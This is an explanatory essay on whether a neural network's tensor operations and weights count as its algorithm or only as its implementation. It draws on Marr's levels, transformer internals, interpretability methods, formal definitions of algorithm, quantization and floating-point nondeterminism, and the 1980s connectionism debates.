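# Are a Neural Network's Weights and Tensor Operations Its Algorithm or Only the Implementation?

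## What do algorithm and implementation mean, and where does a neural network fit?

A neural network is a computer program for which engineers choose the general form of the calculation and a training procedure then adjusts the numbers in it, called weights, until the outputs are good enough. Nearly all of today's language models are transformers, a design from 2017. A transformer with known weights processes any input through a fixed series of matrix multiplications with a few simple nonlinear functions in between, and we can write these steps down exactly. Engineers call the arrays of numbers involved tensors, so we can call this complete account of architecture, weights and operations the "tensor description".

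The tensor description leaves nothing out, but it doesn't help much in understanding how the network does its job. Researchers can inspect every weight and intermediate result of an image classifier, yet Lillicrap and Kording (2019) admitted in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that neither they nor anyone they knew felt able to explain how such a network tells a cat from a dog. Researchers have since found many smaller descriptions of parts of networks, often in terms an outsider can follow. For example, some components determine which state a city is in, and others determine that state's capital. These descriptions explain more than the tensor description, but they match the network only approximately.

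So the exact description explains little, and the one that explains more is only approximate. One might conclude that a network has two algorithms, or that it has one algorithm and an implementation of it. Which is right depends a good deal on what "algorithm" and "implementation" mean.

### Marr's cash register

The usual vocabulary comes from David Marr (1982), a vision researcher who distinguished three kinds of question people ask about any machine that processes information. He introduced them with the example of a supermarket cash register.

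At the computational level, the question is what the machine computes and why. The register adds rather than multiplies because addition fits what people expect from a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The total should not depend on the order in which the goods reach the cashier, or on whether they are split into two piles. Someone who buys an item and returns it should end up having spent nothing. Marr pointed out that these conditions, which don't involve digits or gears, are enough to define addition mathematically.

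The algorithmic level concerns how the machine represents the prices and what procedure it uses to get the total from that representation. Thirty-seven can be written as 37, as XXXVII or as the binary string 100101, and the choice affects which properties are easy to see. A power of ten is easy to recognize in decimal but hard to recognize in binary, and the reverse is true for a power of two. With decimal digits, the familiar procedure starts from the right and carries. To add 37 and 25, it adds 7 and 5 to get 12, writes 2 and carries 1, then adds 3, 2 and the carried 1 to get 6, which gives 62. Another machine could start at 37 and count up twenty-five times. A third could convert both numbers to binary, add 100101 and 11001 to get 111110, and convert back. All three compute the same function by different algorithms.

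The implementation level is the physical one. Gears or a chip can carry out the decimal procedure. Marr wrote that a child who adds two numbers from right to left may be following the same algorithm as the wires and transistors of the shop's cash register. He also mentioned a machine built from Tinkertoys, a children's wooden building set, that never loses at noughts and crosses.

Even when several algorithms give identical answers, Marr thought evidence could bear on which one a machine uses, because different algorithms tend to fail in different ways. A machine that adds by carrying returns 52 for 37 + 25 if it loses the carry. A machine that adds by counting returns 61 if it misses one count, and it also takes longer when the second number is larger. Marr and his colleague Tomaso Poggio replaced their first proposed algorithm for how the brain matches the images from the two eyes, mainly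 because of evidence like this from experiments on human perception. They kept their account of what the brain was computing.

Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr’s Three Levels of Analysis*, argue that Marr’s middle level, the algorithm, adds to a description of the hardware by picking out an organization that produces the same result in machines with quite different parts. Without such patterns, they argue, an investigator could explain a device only by writing down the properties of every part and simulating the whole. They had brains and cells in mind, but someone who has only a network’s weights is in close to the same position. Pillow (2024), however, thinks in *Marr’s three levels of analysis are not useful as a framework* that one could plausibly put a recurrent neural network at any of the three levels.

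The cash register is an easy case because its designers chose its algorithm before they built it. Nobody chose the procedure a trained network uses to add two numbers, or even decided that there should be one.

### What a transformer does with a text

A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In an example from *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026), one common scheme splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces them with the numbers 359, 71 and 66291. Each number is the index of a column in a large table of weights. That column is a vector, a list of numbers, and it is the network's starting representation of the token. Many models add to it another vector that encodes the token's position in the text.

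These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), and each part computes something from the current vectors and adds the result to them. Leaving aside a rescaling step, one layer looks like this:

h′ = h + Attention(h)

new h = h′ + MLP(h′)

Interpretability researchers call the running total the residual stream. It matters to them because the final vector is a sum that includes a term from every component.

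Attention moves information between positions in the text. An attention head uses its weights to compute a query vector for the current token, and a key vector and a value vector for that token and each earlier one. It multiplies the query with each key to get a score, turns the scores into positive shares that sum to one, and outputs the average of the value vectors, weighted by those shares. Several heads run in parallel in every layer. In Keller and Eisenmann's illustration, the vector for "bat" may at first contain features of both sports equipment and animals, and lose the animal features if "baseball" occurs earlier in the text.

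The MLP works on each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, give its standard form:

MLP(h) = W₂ · σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

Here W₁ and W₂ are matrices of weights, b₁ and b₂ are lists of constants that training also sets, and σ is a simple nonlinear function. The original transformer used ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Each row of W₁ belongs to one neuron, and σ's output for that row is the neuron's activation.

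For example, let h = (3, 5). Let W₁ have the rows (−1, 1) and (1, −1), let W₂ have the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), and let all the constants be zero.

- The first neuron receives −1 × 3 + 1 × 5 = 2, and the second receives 1 × 3 − 1 × 5 = −2.
- ReLU keeps the 2 and turns the −2 into 0, so the activations are (2, 0).
- W₂ passes these on unchanged, and the layer outputs (2, 0).
- Adding the output to h gives (5, 5).

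If the input is (7, 4) instead, the activations are (0, 3) and the result is (7, 7). For any input, both entries become the larger of the two numbers. In Marr's terms, the function is "take the maximum", and the procedure is to subtract each number from the other, drop the negative difference and add the positive one to the smaller number.

With two neurons, that procedure is simply the matrix arithmetic put into words. The arithmetic in real models can't be put into words this way, because their vectors have thousands of entries, each MLP layer has even more neurons, and a single neuron often responds to several seemingly unrelated things.

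After the last layer, one more matrix and a final normalization turn the vector at each position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary that it comes next. One run from input to output is called a forward pass. The weights are the same in every forward pass, but the activations, which are all the numbers the network computes along the way, depend on the input.

### Looking for the mechanism

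Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a network's behaviour by what happens inside it, and much of the work is looking for circuits. A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that researchers believe carries out a particular task. Keller and Eisenmann describe one from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by Anthropic. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model first identifies the state internally as Texas, then uses that to reach Austin.

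Researchers test a claim like this by intervening in the network. In activation patching, they run the network on one input but replace some internal activations with those from another. If the replacements come from a question about a city in California and the answer changes from Austin to Sacramento, the replaced activations probably represented the state. Ablation is a cruder method in which researchers set a component's contribution to zero, or to its average over many inputs, and measure how much worse the network does. They can also ablate everything outside a circuit to see whether the circuit can do the task alone. Usually it can do so only partly. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically accounts for 60 to 80% of the variance in behaviour.

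### Three things that go by the name of algorithm

People who talk about "the algorithm" of a neural network may mean the training procedure, the forward pass, or the procedure the trained network has learned. Switching between these meanings without saying so causes a lot of confusion.

Many machine-learning researchers would first think of the training procedure as the algorithm. In *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning*, Hamrick and Mohamed (2020) applied Marr's levels to DQN, a system that learned to play Atari games. At the computational level, DQN's goal is to collect as much reward as possible. Its algorithm is Q-learning, a rule for improving estimates of how much reward each action will bring, and a designer could have chosen a different learning rule for the same goal. The neural network appears only at the implementation level, along with the optimizer and other engineering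 details. But when Hamrick and Mohamed analyzed DQN's image-processing network alone, they placed the network at the algorithmic level and the processors at the implementation level. They acknowledged this shift and recommended changing the scope of the analysis to suit the question.

Training procedures are comparatively easy to understand. In the basic version, the program measures the error in the network's predictions, works out which direction to change each weight to reduce that error, moves every weight a small step in that direction, and repeats. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) notes that students write such programs in their first machine-learning course. It contrasts them with the finished network, whose weights are open to inspection but far too numerous for anyone to survey. A person can therefore understand how the weights were produced without understanding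 what they do.

The forward pass is a different program. Phuong and Hutter (2022), in *Formal Algorithms for Transformers*, wrote it out for GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, in eleven lines of pseudocode, and listed the training algorithm separately. Those eleven lines are an algorithm by ordinary programming standards, and Keller and Eisenmann also call the series of matrix multiplications the "computer algorithm" that turns input text into output text. But the same lines describe every network with that architecture, including one with random weights that produces gibberish. They completely determine how a particular model behaves only when combined with its weights.

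That leaves the procedure the network has learned, which is how this model, with these weights, finds the capital of a state or adds two numbers. We can ask the same questions about it that Marr asked about the register, such as whether it carries digits when it adds. Keller and Eisenmann also use "algorithm" in this sense. They assign circuit analysis to Marr's algorithmic level and the study of single neurons to the implementation level, a few pages after calling the matrix multiplications an algorithm. Both uses are natural, so the ambiguity is easy to miss.

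A trained network may not always have learned a procedure short enough to state. Lillicrap and Kording pointed out that three rules are enough to never lose at noughts and crosses, although a game can go 255,168 ways. For Go, nobody has found a short set of rules that plays well, and a network that plays it well has to reflect the complexity of the game. They suspected that much of what a capable network learns is also detailed information about the world that can't be summarized compactly. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) is more optimistic. It accepts that some trained networks may have no satisfying description, but argues that it is reasonable to expect at least something shorter than a list of all the weights and activity values. Even if such a description exists, it need not be an algorithm.

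The dispute is about the forward pass and the learned procedure; training matters only as the process that produced the weights. The two may be separate algorithms at different levels, or a single algorithm and the machinery that runs it. There is also a question of which one determines what the model computes, since a circuit and the full network sometimes give different answers for the same input. A published circuit may be an algorithm that the network follows, or it may be a useful summary of the network's implementation.

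## Do the tensor operations themselves count as an algorithm?

A forward pass looks very much like an algorithm. It applies a fixed series of simple operations to a text and then stops. A graphics chip or a laptop can run it, and a person could do it by hand. The smallest version of GPT-2 has about 124 million weights and uses nearly all of them once per token, so a person doing one multiplication every ten seconds, without sleep, would need about forty years to process a single token. Marr thought that a child and a cash register could follow the same algorithm when they add. By the same reasoning, the chip, the laptop and the person could follow the same algorithm when they evaluate a network.

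Computer scientists don't agree on what an algorithm is. In *What is an algorithm?*, Gurevich (2011) doubts that anyone can define the notion in full generality, at least for now, because it keeps growing. He compares it to the notion of number, which started with the positive integers and came to include fractions, real numbers and complex numbers. The notion of an algorithm has likewise grown from step-by-step algorithms to include parallel, interactive and quantum ones. But good definitions exist for the step-by-step kind, and we can check whether the forward pass meets them.

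### Definitions of an algorithm

Donald Knuth's textbook *The Art of Computer Programming*, first published in 1968, has the best-known list of requirements for an algorithm. An algorithm must finish after a finite number of steps, and every step must be precise. It may take inputs and must produce at least one output. Its operations must be basic enough that a person could in principle do them exactly, in a finite time, with pencil and paper.

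Exactness is the only requirement that causes trouble. A transformer's equations use real numbers, which can have infinitely many digits, and attention uses exponentials, whose values nearly always do, so nobody can write them out in full. A computer runs a rounded version, which meets Knuth's requirement as long as someone states the rounding rules. Gurevich considers the same worry about bisection, which finds where a function crosses zero by repeatedly halving an interval, and still counts it as an algorithm.

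Gurevich's own definition covers step-by-step procedures and has three postulates. The procedure moves through a sequence of states. The states are abstract, so it doesn't matter which symbols or objects represent them. Each step involves only a limited part of the state, and the limit may depend on the algorithm but not on the input. A transformer layer treated as a single step breaks the third postulate, because longer texts need more work. An attention head computes 55 scores for 10 tokens and 5,050 for 100. But the forward pass qualifies as an algorithm if we split the layer into single multiplications, or if we use Gurevich and Andreas Blass's extended definition for parallel algorithms. Gurevich adds that every algorithm has its own natural level of abstraction, which may be very low, so we can't disqualify matrix arithmetic just for being low-level.

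Moschovakis (2000), in *What Is an Algorithm?*, argues that an algorithm is a system of equations that define a function, often partly in terms of itself, and that machines only implement it. His main example is mergesort: to sort a list, sort the first half, sort the second half, and merge the results. These equations don't specify which half to sort first, or whether to sort both at once. Different compilers settle this in different ways and produce different machines, so Moschovakis concludes that no single machine can be the mergesort algorithm. The forward pass fits this definition well. Its equations give the output of each attention head in terms of the layer's input, but they don't specify the order in which a chip computes the heads. The equations would then be the algorithm, and the code for a particular chip would be an implementation.

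Gurevich objects that equations alone aren't an algorithm, because they don't specify how to carry out the calculation. This disagreement makes little difference for a forward pass, since each layer depends only on earlier ones and a machine can compute them in order.

A bigger difficulty is that these definitions let us choose the size of a step. Moschovakis defines algorithms relative to a set of operations that we take as given. If matrix multiplication is given, a layer takes only a few steps, but if only arithmetic on single numbers is given, it takes millions. We could even take the whole network as given and describe the algorithm as "apply the network". *When are two algorithms the same?* (Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich, 2008) shows how a large step can hide a difference between two programs. One program finds an answer by asking six yes-or-no questions, each chosen based on the previous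 answer. The other gets the answers to all 63 questions the first might have asked and looks up the result in an enormous table. If each program does all this in a single step, Gurevich's definition treats them as the same algorithm, and the difference appears only when we write them out in smaller steps.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) leaves open what counts as an algorithm and relies on clear examples of computational models, including neural networks, Turing machines and Python programs.

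*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) nevertheless puts matrix multiplication at Marr's implementation level, together with the way the hardware carries it out. But an engineer can replace the chip and keep the matrix multiplications, so they aren't the physical level that Marr meant. They are implementation only relative to whatever procedure the network has learned, because they carry out that procedure.

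### Interpreters and programs

The main argument against calling the forward pass the network's algorithm is that the same code runs every model with the same architecture, whatever the model has learned to do. The code is like an interpreter, a program that runs other programs. The Python interpreter can sort a list or play chess, depending on the script. Gurevich remarks in *The Sequential ASM Thesis* that we can view a programming language as an algorithm that runs a given program on given data. Seen this way, the forward-pass code is the interpreter, the weights are the program and the text is the data. Describing the forward-pass code would then not explain how a particular model does a task, just as describing the Python interpreter would not explain how a script sorts a list.

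The comparison isn't perfect, because a Python script determines which operations happen and in what order, while a standard transformer does the same operations in the same order whatever its weights are. Still, weights can hold a program in quite a literal sense, since researchers have compiled short hand-written programs into them.

More importantly, the tensor description includes the weights, so it corresponds to the interpreter and the script together, and nobody would deny that those amount to an algorithm. The remaining objection is that people can't read this script. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, cite a common comparison between interpretability and reverse engineering a compiled program. They argue that without some interpretation, Marr's levels apply to a trained network only trivially, with its vectors as the representations and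 its forward pass as the algorithm. That seems right, but calling the forward pass the algorithm can be both trivial and true.

Low-level code can hide an algorithm, and it can even remove the difference between two algorithms. Blass and colleagues give the example of Euclid's method for finding the largest number that divides two others. The usual version works with remainders. For 48 and 18, it divides 48 by 18 and gets remainder 12, divides 18 by 12 and gets remainder 6, then divides 12 by 6 and gets remainder 0, so the answer is 6. Euclid's own version only subtracts. It computes 48 − 18 = 30, 30 − 18 = 12, 18 − 12 = 6 and 12 − 6 = 6, which leaves both numbers equal to 6. People can reasonably disagree about whether these are one algorithm or two. But on a simple machine that writes numbers as rows of strokes, the natural way to divide is to subtract repeatedly, so both versions can become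 the same program. Someone who had only that program couldn't tell which version its author had in mind.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi raise a related problem with what they call the "straightforward explanation", which is a trace of every intermediate result as a network f computes the output y from the input x. Such a trace exists for any network and any input. It is a formal proof that f(x) = y, but they point out that it is typically neither concise nor illuminating. For the earlier two-neuron layer that takes the maximum of two numbers, the trace for the input (3, 5) is a few lines of arithmetic that prove the output is (5, 5). But neither this trace nor the one for (7, 4) includes the fact that the layer always outputs the larger number twice.

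This doesn't rule out the forward pass being an algorithm. A trace covers one input, while the tensor description covers all of them. Mergesort is clearly an algorithm, yet a record of every comparison it made on one list would be just as tedious. The record would show that the list came out sorted without explaining why the method works. The straightforward explanation is better evidence for a weaker claim, that someone can have a complete algorithm and still not understand how it does its task.

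### When two networks share an algorithm

If the tensor description is the network's algorithm, it should help us decide when two networks have the same algorithm. Two programs can compute the same function using different algorithms. *When are two algorithms the same?* (2025, not the 2008 paper of the same title) gives the example of finding the cheapest set of links that connects a group of points, where a fast method and a brute-force search reach the same answer by very different means. Requiring identical program text would be too strict, though. *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* treats this as an extreme view, on which every program is its own algorithm. It proposes grouping programs that are "essentially the same" instead, and says that deciding which programs belong together is subjective.

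A list of weights is close to the strict extreme. Consider a network with two ReLU neurons that computes the distance between two numbers. The first neuron subtracts the second number from the first, the other neuron subtracts the other way round, ReLU removes whichever difference is negative, and the network adds up what is left. We can swap the neurons, or multiply the first neuron's input weights by 10 and divide its output weight by 10:

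| Version | Input weights, first neuron | Input weights, second neuron | Output weights | Activations for (7, 4) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) | (1, 1) | (3, 0) | 3 |
| Swapped | (−1, 1) | (1, −1) | (1, 1) | (0, 3) | 3 |
| Scaled | (10, −10) | (−1, 1) | (0.1, 1) | (30, 0) | 3 |

Swapping makes no difference because the network only adds the two contributions. Scaling makes none because, for any positive number c,

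ReLU(cz) = c · ReLU(z), and so (1/c) · ReLU(cz) = ReLU(z).

If the neuron also has a constant, we have to multiply that by c too. Any positive c works, so infinitely many sets of weights compute the distance in what most people would call the same way.

Large networks have far more of these variants. Ten neurons can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, and a layer of a real model has thousands. Swapping neurons works for all of these models, but scaling a neuron works exactly only for ReLU and a few similar activation functions, and many newer models use smoother ones. Attention allows other changes, such as doubling every query and halving every key, which leaves all the scores the same.

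Someone who thinks the forward pass is the algorithm can accept all this if they don't tie the algorithm to particular weights. Moschovakis treats two systems of equations as the same algorithm if we can turn one into the other by reordering the equations and replacing the values with copies that have the same structure. Swapping neurons reorders the equations, and scaling replaces an activation with a copy ten times as large, so by this definition the table contains only one algorithm.

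Moschovakis's test still separates some networks that we might want to group together. Suppose we replace the first neuron with two identical ones, each with half the output weight. The function is the same, but the network now does one calculation twice. Moschovakis discusses a similar case, a procedure that computes a value twice when once would be enough, and maintains that the shorter version is a different algorithm. He accepts that his test draws very fine distinctions, and that the theory also needs coarser tests that ignore simple optimizations.

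Rounding is a harder case. To save memory, engineers often quantize a model, which means storing a copy with each weight rounded to fewer bits. A 16-bit number has 65,536 possible values, while a 4-bit number has only 16. The copy gives slightly different probabilities for almost any text, so it computes a different function from the original, and reordering or rescaling can't turn one into the other. Yet most people who use the copy would say that it works the same way.

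The distance network shows why. Training rarely produces whole numbers, so suppose it gave the first neuron the input weights (0.98, −1.03) and the second (−0.99, 1.01), with output weights of 1. For (7, 4), the first neuron's activation is 6.86 − 4.12 = 2.74, the second's is zero, and the output is 2.74. Rounding every weight to the nearest whole number gives the original network in the table, which outputs 3. Both networks subtract in each direction and keep the positive difference. The rounded network is more accurate here, although rounding usually reduces accuracy somewhat in real models.

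It is also unclear how much rounding would turn a model into a different algorithm. Blass and colleagues describe the same problem for quicksort, which picks one item from a list, separates the rest into smaller and larger items, and then sorts each group in the same way. Some versions pick the median of three items. Using the median of five or seven instead would hardly make it a new algorithm. But if we keep increasing the number until it covers the entire list, finding the median is practically as hard as sorting, and the procedure no longer looks much like quicksort, even though no particular step made the difference. We could likewise take a 16-bit model and remove one bit of precision at a time. Losing the first bit would barely matter, but an ordinary model with one bit per weight would probably produce nonsense.

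The 2025 paper suggests measuring the distance between programs, instead of looking for a yes-or-no answer, along chains of changes that preserve what the program computes. This would suit swapped and scaled networks. It doesn't help with a rounded copy, because the copy computes something else and no such chain can reach it.

Blass and colleagues conclude that no precise, all-purpose relation captures "the same algorithm", and that the answer depends on what people want to do. They note that a difference in memory needs can make two programs different algorithms to someone who writes software for phones, while someone who writes for larger computers may ignore it. The same applies to a model and its rounded copy. Memory doesn't matter to someone who wants to know whether a model carries digits when it adds, so for that person the two are the same algorithm unless the rounding interferes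 with the carrying. That person is looking for something that stays the same when we swap neurons, rescale them or round them a little, and each of these changes the weights.

### How exact is the exact description?

Rounding also happens during every forward pass, because computers usually store a network's numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a limited number of significant digits. The order of additions can therefore change the sum. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1000, 4 and 4. If it goes from left to right, it first gets 1004, which it rounds to 1000. Adding the other 4 gives 1000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1000 + 8 = 1008, which it rounds to 1010.

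One entry in a matrix product can be a sum of thousands of terms. Graphics chips split these sums into pieces and add the pieces in parallel. The split can depend on the type of chip, the software and the batch size (the number of inputs processed together). It usually has only a tiny effect on the result. But when two tokens are almost equally likely to come next, it can change which one gets the higher probability, and the model then continues from a different text.

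Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab measured this in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). They asked a large Qwen3 model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, always taking the most likely token to rule out random sampling, and got 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 runs placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". When the researchers changed the code so that the order of additions no longer depended on the batch size, all 1,000 answers were the same. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Jiayi Yuan and colleagues also varied the type and number of chips, which changed the accuracy of one reasoning model by up to 9%.

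Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe experiments on neural networks as perfectly reproducible. That is true only if researchers also keep the hardware, software and batch fixed, and the tensor description normally includes none of these. It specifies exact mathematics, which the machine only approximates. We could add the rounding rules and the order of every addition, which would also meet Knuth's criteria. But the description would then apply to only one setup, and we would need a new one for the same weights on another chip.

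The tensor description therefore relates to the chip much as decimal addition relates to the gears in a cash register. Different machines can carry it out, each with its own small errors. This is a good reason to call it an algorithm, specifically one for evaluating the network, which takes a text and produces the probabilities that these weights assign to the next token. An engineer moving a model to a new chip needs exactly this description. It is much less useful for explaining how the model adds 37 and 25, because the model goes through the same series of operations when it names the capital of Texas. A better account of how it adds would have to find what differs between the two cases in the weights and activations.

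## How did researchers of the 1980s answer the question for earlier networks?

Psychologists and philosophers argued over much the same question in the 1980s, when neural networks were tiny and served mainly as models of the human mind. In this approach, called connectionism, a network consisted of simple units with weighted connections between them, and each unit calculated its activation from the activations of its neighbours. Rival theories described the mind as more like an ordinary computer program, which stores symbols and applies rules to them. Both sides agreed that the brain was some kind of network, but they disagreed about whether a network model was a new theory of how people think or only a theory of the hardware that runs such a program.

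### Broadbent's objection

An early exchange concerned memory for words. In John Morton's 1969 logogen model, the mind has a detector for each word, called a logogen, which responds when it has received enough evidence for that word. People recognize a word more easily if they have recently come across it, but the benefit depends partly on whether they saw or heard it, and even on the format of the word. To explain this, the theory needed several detectors for the same word. James McClelland and David Rumelhart proposed a network without word detectors, in which each word is a pattern of activation over many units and each unit takes part in many patterns. Presenting a word differently changes its pattern, and therefore how much the earlier encounter helps, so their model needs no extra detectors.

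In a 1985 reply, the British psychologist Donald Broadbent accepted that memory is probably distributed in this way. But according to *Levels Indeed! A Response to Broadbent* (Rumelhart and McClelland, 1985), he thought this was a fact about implementation, and that psychological evidence had no bearing on it because psychology is about Marr's computational level. He also argued that a system with a separate place for each memory could compute anything a distributed network can.

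Rumelhart and McClelland answered that Broadbent had left out the algorithmic level, where most psychological theories belong, including Morton's. Psychologists measure how long a task takes, which problems people find hard, and how much worse they do when there is noise. None of this matters at the computational level, which concerns only what function the mind computes. Two sorting methods that produce the same list are equivalent at that level, but they can take very different amounts of time. To sort 1,000 items, a method that compares every pair needs 499,500 comparisons, while mergesort needs fewer than 9,000.

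They added that two models can make the same predictions without one implementing the other. The models may make different assumptions whose predictions happen to agree on the cases tested so far. This seems right, and it makes their network a competitor to the logogen model at the same level.

### Compilers and physics

Rumelhart and McClelland still thought Broadbent was partly right, because their model seemed in some sense to be at a lower level than Morton's logogen model. Many of their colleagues compared the logogen model to a program in Pascal, a high-level language popular at the time, and the network to the assembly code that a compiler produces from it, which is much closer to the machine's instructions. If the two are equivalent, it makes sense to use the one that is easier to read.

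Rumelhart and McClelland considered this comparison very misleading. Assembly code matches a Pascal program exactly only when a compiler produced it from that program, and most possible assembly programs are not produced this way. For example, a programmer can write assembly code that overwrites its own instructions as it runs, and no ordinary Pascal program compiles into that. A rough description of such code in Pascal might still be useful, but there may be no exact one. Since no compiler produced the mind from a higher-level program, they saw no reason to expect an exact higher-level description of it.

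Rumelhart and McClelland preferred a comparison from physics, which they credited to their colleague Paul Smolensky. Newtonian mechanics and quantum field theory make practically the same predictions for a thrown ball. Newtonian mechanics is far easier to use, but it fails for an electron in an atom. Physicists understand why it works when it does, and they know when to switch to the deeper theory. Rumelhart and McClelland thought that word detectors were likewise useful approximations to what goes on in a network.

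Approximations of this kind can raise questions that have no answer in the deeper theory. Someone who uses the logogen model has to decide how many logogens a word has. Suppose the printed word "dog" activates ten units and the handwritten word also activates ten, with five units in common. It would be arbitrary to call this one logogen or two. Rumelhart and McClelland write that a distributed network can have "the functional equivalent of half a logogen" without any problem.

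On this view, the network is the actual algorithm, and the word detectors are an approximate summary of it. But the compiler argument shows only that an exact higher-level description might not exist, so someone could still find one for a particular network. Rumelhart and McClelland also allowed for several sublevels within the algorithmic level, so they weren't committed to the network being the only description at that level.

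### Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma

The best-known attack on connectionism came from the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), they defended what they called the classical view that thoughts have parts, much as sentences do, and that mental processes respond to how those parts are put together.

They illustrated the difference with two simple machines that infer A from "A&B". The classical machine has a tape, and whenever an expression of the form P&Q appears on it, the machine writes P. This works for any P and Q, so the same rule also gets C from "C&D". The connectionist machine has a node labelled "A&B" that activates a node labelled "A". The symbol "A&B" on the tape contains the symbol "A", but the first node doesn't contain the second. The labels are only for human readers, and changing them wouldn't affect how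 the machine runs. Getting C from "C&D" would take another pair of nodes and another connection.

Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that human thought needs the classical kind of structure because it is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. This is easy to explain if both thoughts consist of the same three parts, but if each thought is a separate node, a mind could easily have one without the other.

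Some connectionists had suggested representing a thought as a set of features, such as {John-subject, loves, Mary-object}. Fodor and Pylyshyn pointed out that this fails as soon as someone has two thoughts at once. If John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally, the set is

{John-subject, loves, Mary-object, Bill-subject, hates, Sally-object}.

But the set is the same if John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary. One could add features for whole combinations, such as being the one who loves Mary, but the number of features would have to grow roughly with the number of sentences in the language.

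They didn't deny that a network could have the right structure, since a network can implement a Turing machine and so run any symbolic program. But in that case, they said, the symbolic program would be the theory of thought, and the network would only explain how the brain runs it. So either the connectionists' networks couldn't explain systematic thought, or they merely implemented a classical system that could.

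The second half of the dilemma depends on what "implement" means. If a network carries out a symbolic program exactly, the program predicts everything the network does on the task, apart from things like speed and breakdowns. But a network could also follow a symbolic program only roughly, yet closely enough to be systematic in most cases. Fodor and Pylyshyn's two options leave out this case, which is the one Rumelhart and McClelland had in mind.

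### Does it matter what runs the program?

Other critics objected to calling connectionism "merely" a theory of implementation. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, agreed that it is a theory of implementation but denied that psychologists can therefore ignore it. Psychologists could ignore it only if they could explain thinking without knowing what kind of machine does it, and Chater and Oaksford doubted that they could.

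Their simplest argument is about speed. Neurons are slow, and connectionists had estimated that the brain has time for only about 100 sequential steps in any mental process that takes less than a second. Most people can add 1,000,000 and 1,000,000 in that time. Counting up from the first number by ones would always give the right answer, but it would take a million steps, so it can't be what people do. This would be true even if the limit were a hundred times higher.

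They also argued that some useful abilities come directly from the way networks store information. One of their examples, borrowed from Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues, is a person who learns that chimpanzees like onions and then thinks it more likely that gorillas do too. To see how this can work, suppose "chimpanzee" activates units 1, 2 and 3, and "gorilla" activates units 1, 2 and 4. All four units connect to a unit for "likes onions", with weights that start at zero. Training on chimpanzees raises the first three weights to 1/3:

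- chimpanzee: 1/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 1
- gorilla: 1/3 + 1/3 + 0 = 2/3

The network now treats gorillas as fairly likely to enjoy onions, although nobody gave it a rule about gorillas. Further training can store the fact that they don't. Chater and Oaksford thought a purely symbolic system would struggle with such default assumptions. For example, if Fred passes the window at nine every morning to buy a newspaper, a neighbour will expect him to do so today, unless it is Christmas, someone is mugging him, or he is already reading *The Times*. A symbolic system would need rules to cover an endless number of such exceptions.

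Chater and Oaksford admitted that connectionist work on such problems was at an early stage, and their example about gorillas is very different from the one about Fred. It is also odd to call these facts implementation, because the gorilla result depends on how the network represents animals, and Marr put representation at the algorithmic level. Rumelhart and McClelland had also treated speed and resistance to noise as algorithmic. Chater and Oaksford called connectionism a theory of implementation, but they defended much of what Rumelhart and McClelland had claimed for it as an algorithmic theory.

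### Smolensky's level below concepts

Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, gave the most detailed account of how a network could follow rules only approximately. He distinguished a conceptual level, whose elements are concepts that people consciously use, from a subconceptual level, whose elements are individual units and connections. A concept such as coffee is a pattern over many units, and each unit belongs to many such patterns. He placed the subconceptual level above the level of real neurons, which his networks resembled only loosely.

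The pattern for a concept also varies with context. Pylyshyn suggested finding the representation of coffee by subtracting the representation of a cup without coffee from that of a cup with coffee. Smolensky noted that this leaves features such as a hot brown liquid touching porcelain, and that starting with a can of coffee or a man with coffee would leave something different. The results are similar enough to play nearly the same role as a single symbol, but they aren't identical.

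Smolensky's central hypothesis was that people can generally work with complete and precise laws of intuitive thinking only at the subconceptual level. Descriptions in terms of concepts and rules would be incomplete, informal or inexact. He made an exception for conscious rule-following, such as working through a memorized procedure, which he thought a symbolic account could describe quite precisely.

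His main illustration was a network that answers questions about a simple electric circuit, such as what happens to the voltages if a resistance goes up. Its units represent small facts about the circuit and combinations of facts that the laws of physics allow, and they change their values hundreds of times before the network settles on an answer. The network contains many weak, competing constraints rather than Ohm's law, which says that voltage equals current times resistance. Yet with a well-posed question and unlimited time, it always gets the answer right, as if it contained the law. If the question specifies that the current and the resistance both went up while the voltage went down, no answer can satisfy Ohm's law, and the network settles on one that violates as few constraints as possible. It also makes more mistakes when it has too little time to settle.

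Ohm's law therefore describes this network well under some conditions and poorly under others, and the weights explain both. But Smolensky and a colleague built the knowledge into the network by hand, so the example shows that such a system is possible without showing that training produces one.

In his reply to commentators, Smolensky distinguished two ways a symbolic program can describe a network. If the network implements the program, its higher-level states follow the program exactly. If the network is what he called a refinement of the program, those states follow it approximately in certain circumstances, and the reason can be worked out from the network's own laws. He thought Marr's levels fit implementation much better than refinement, because Marr's examples were machines that carry out their algorithms exactly.

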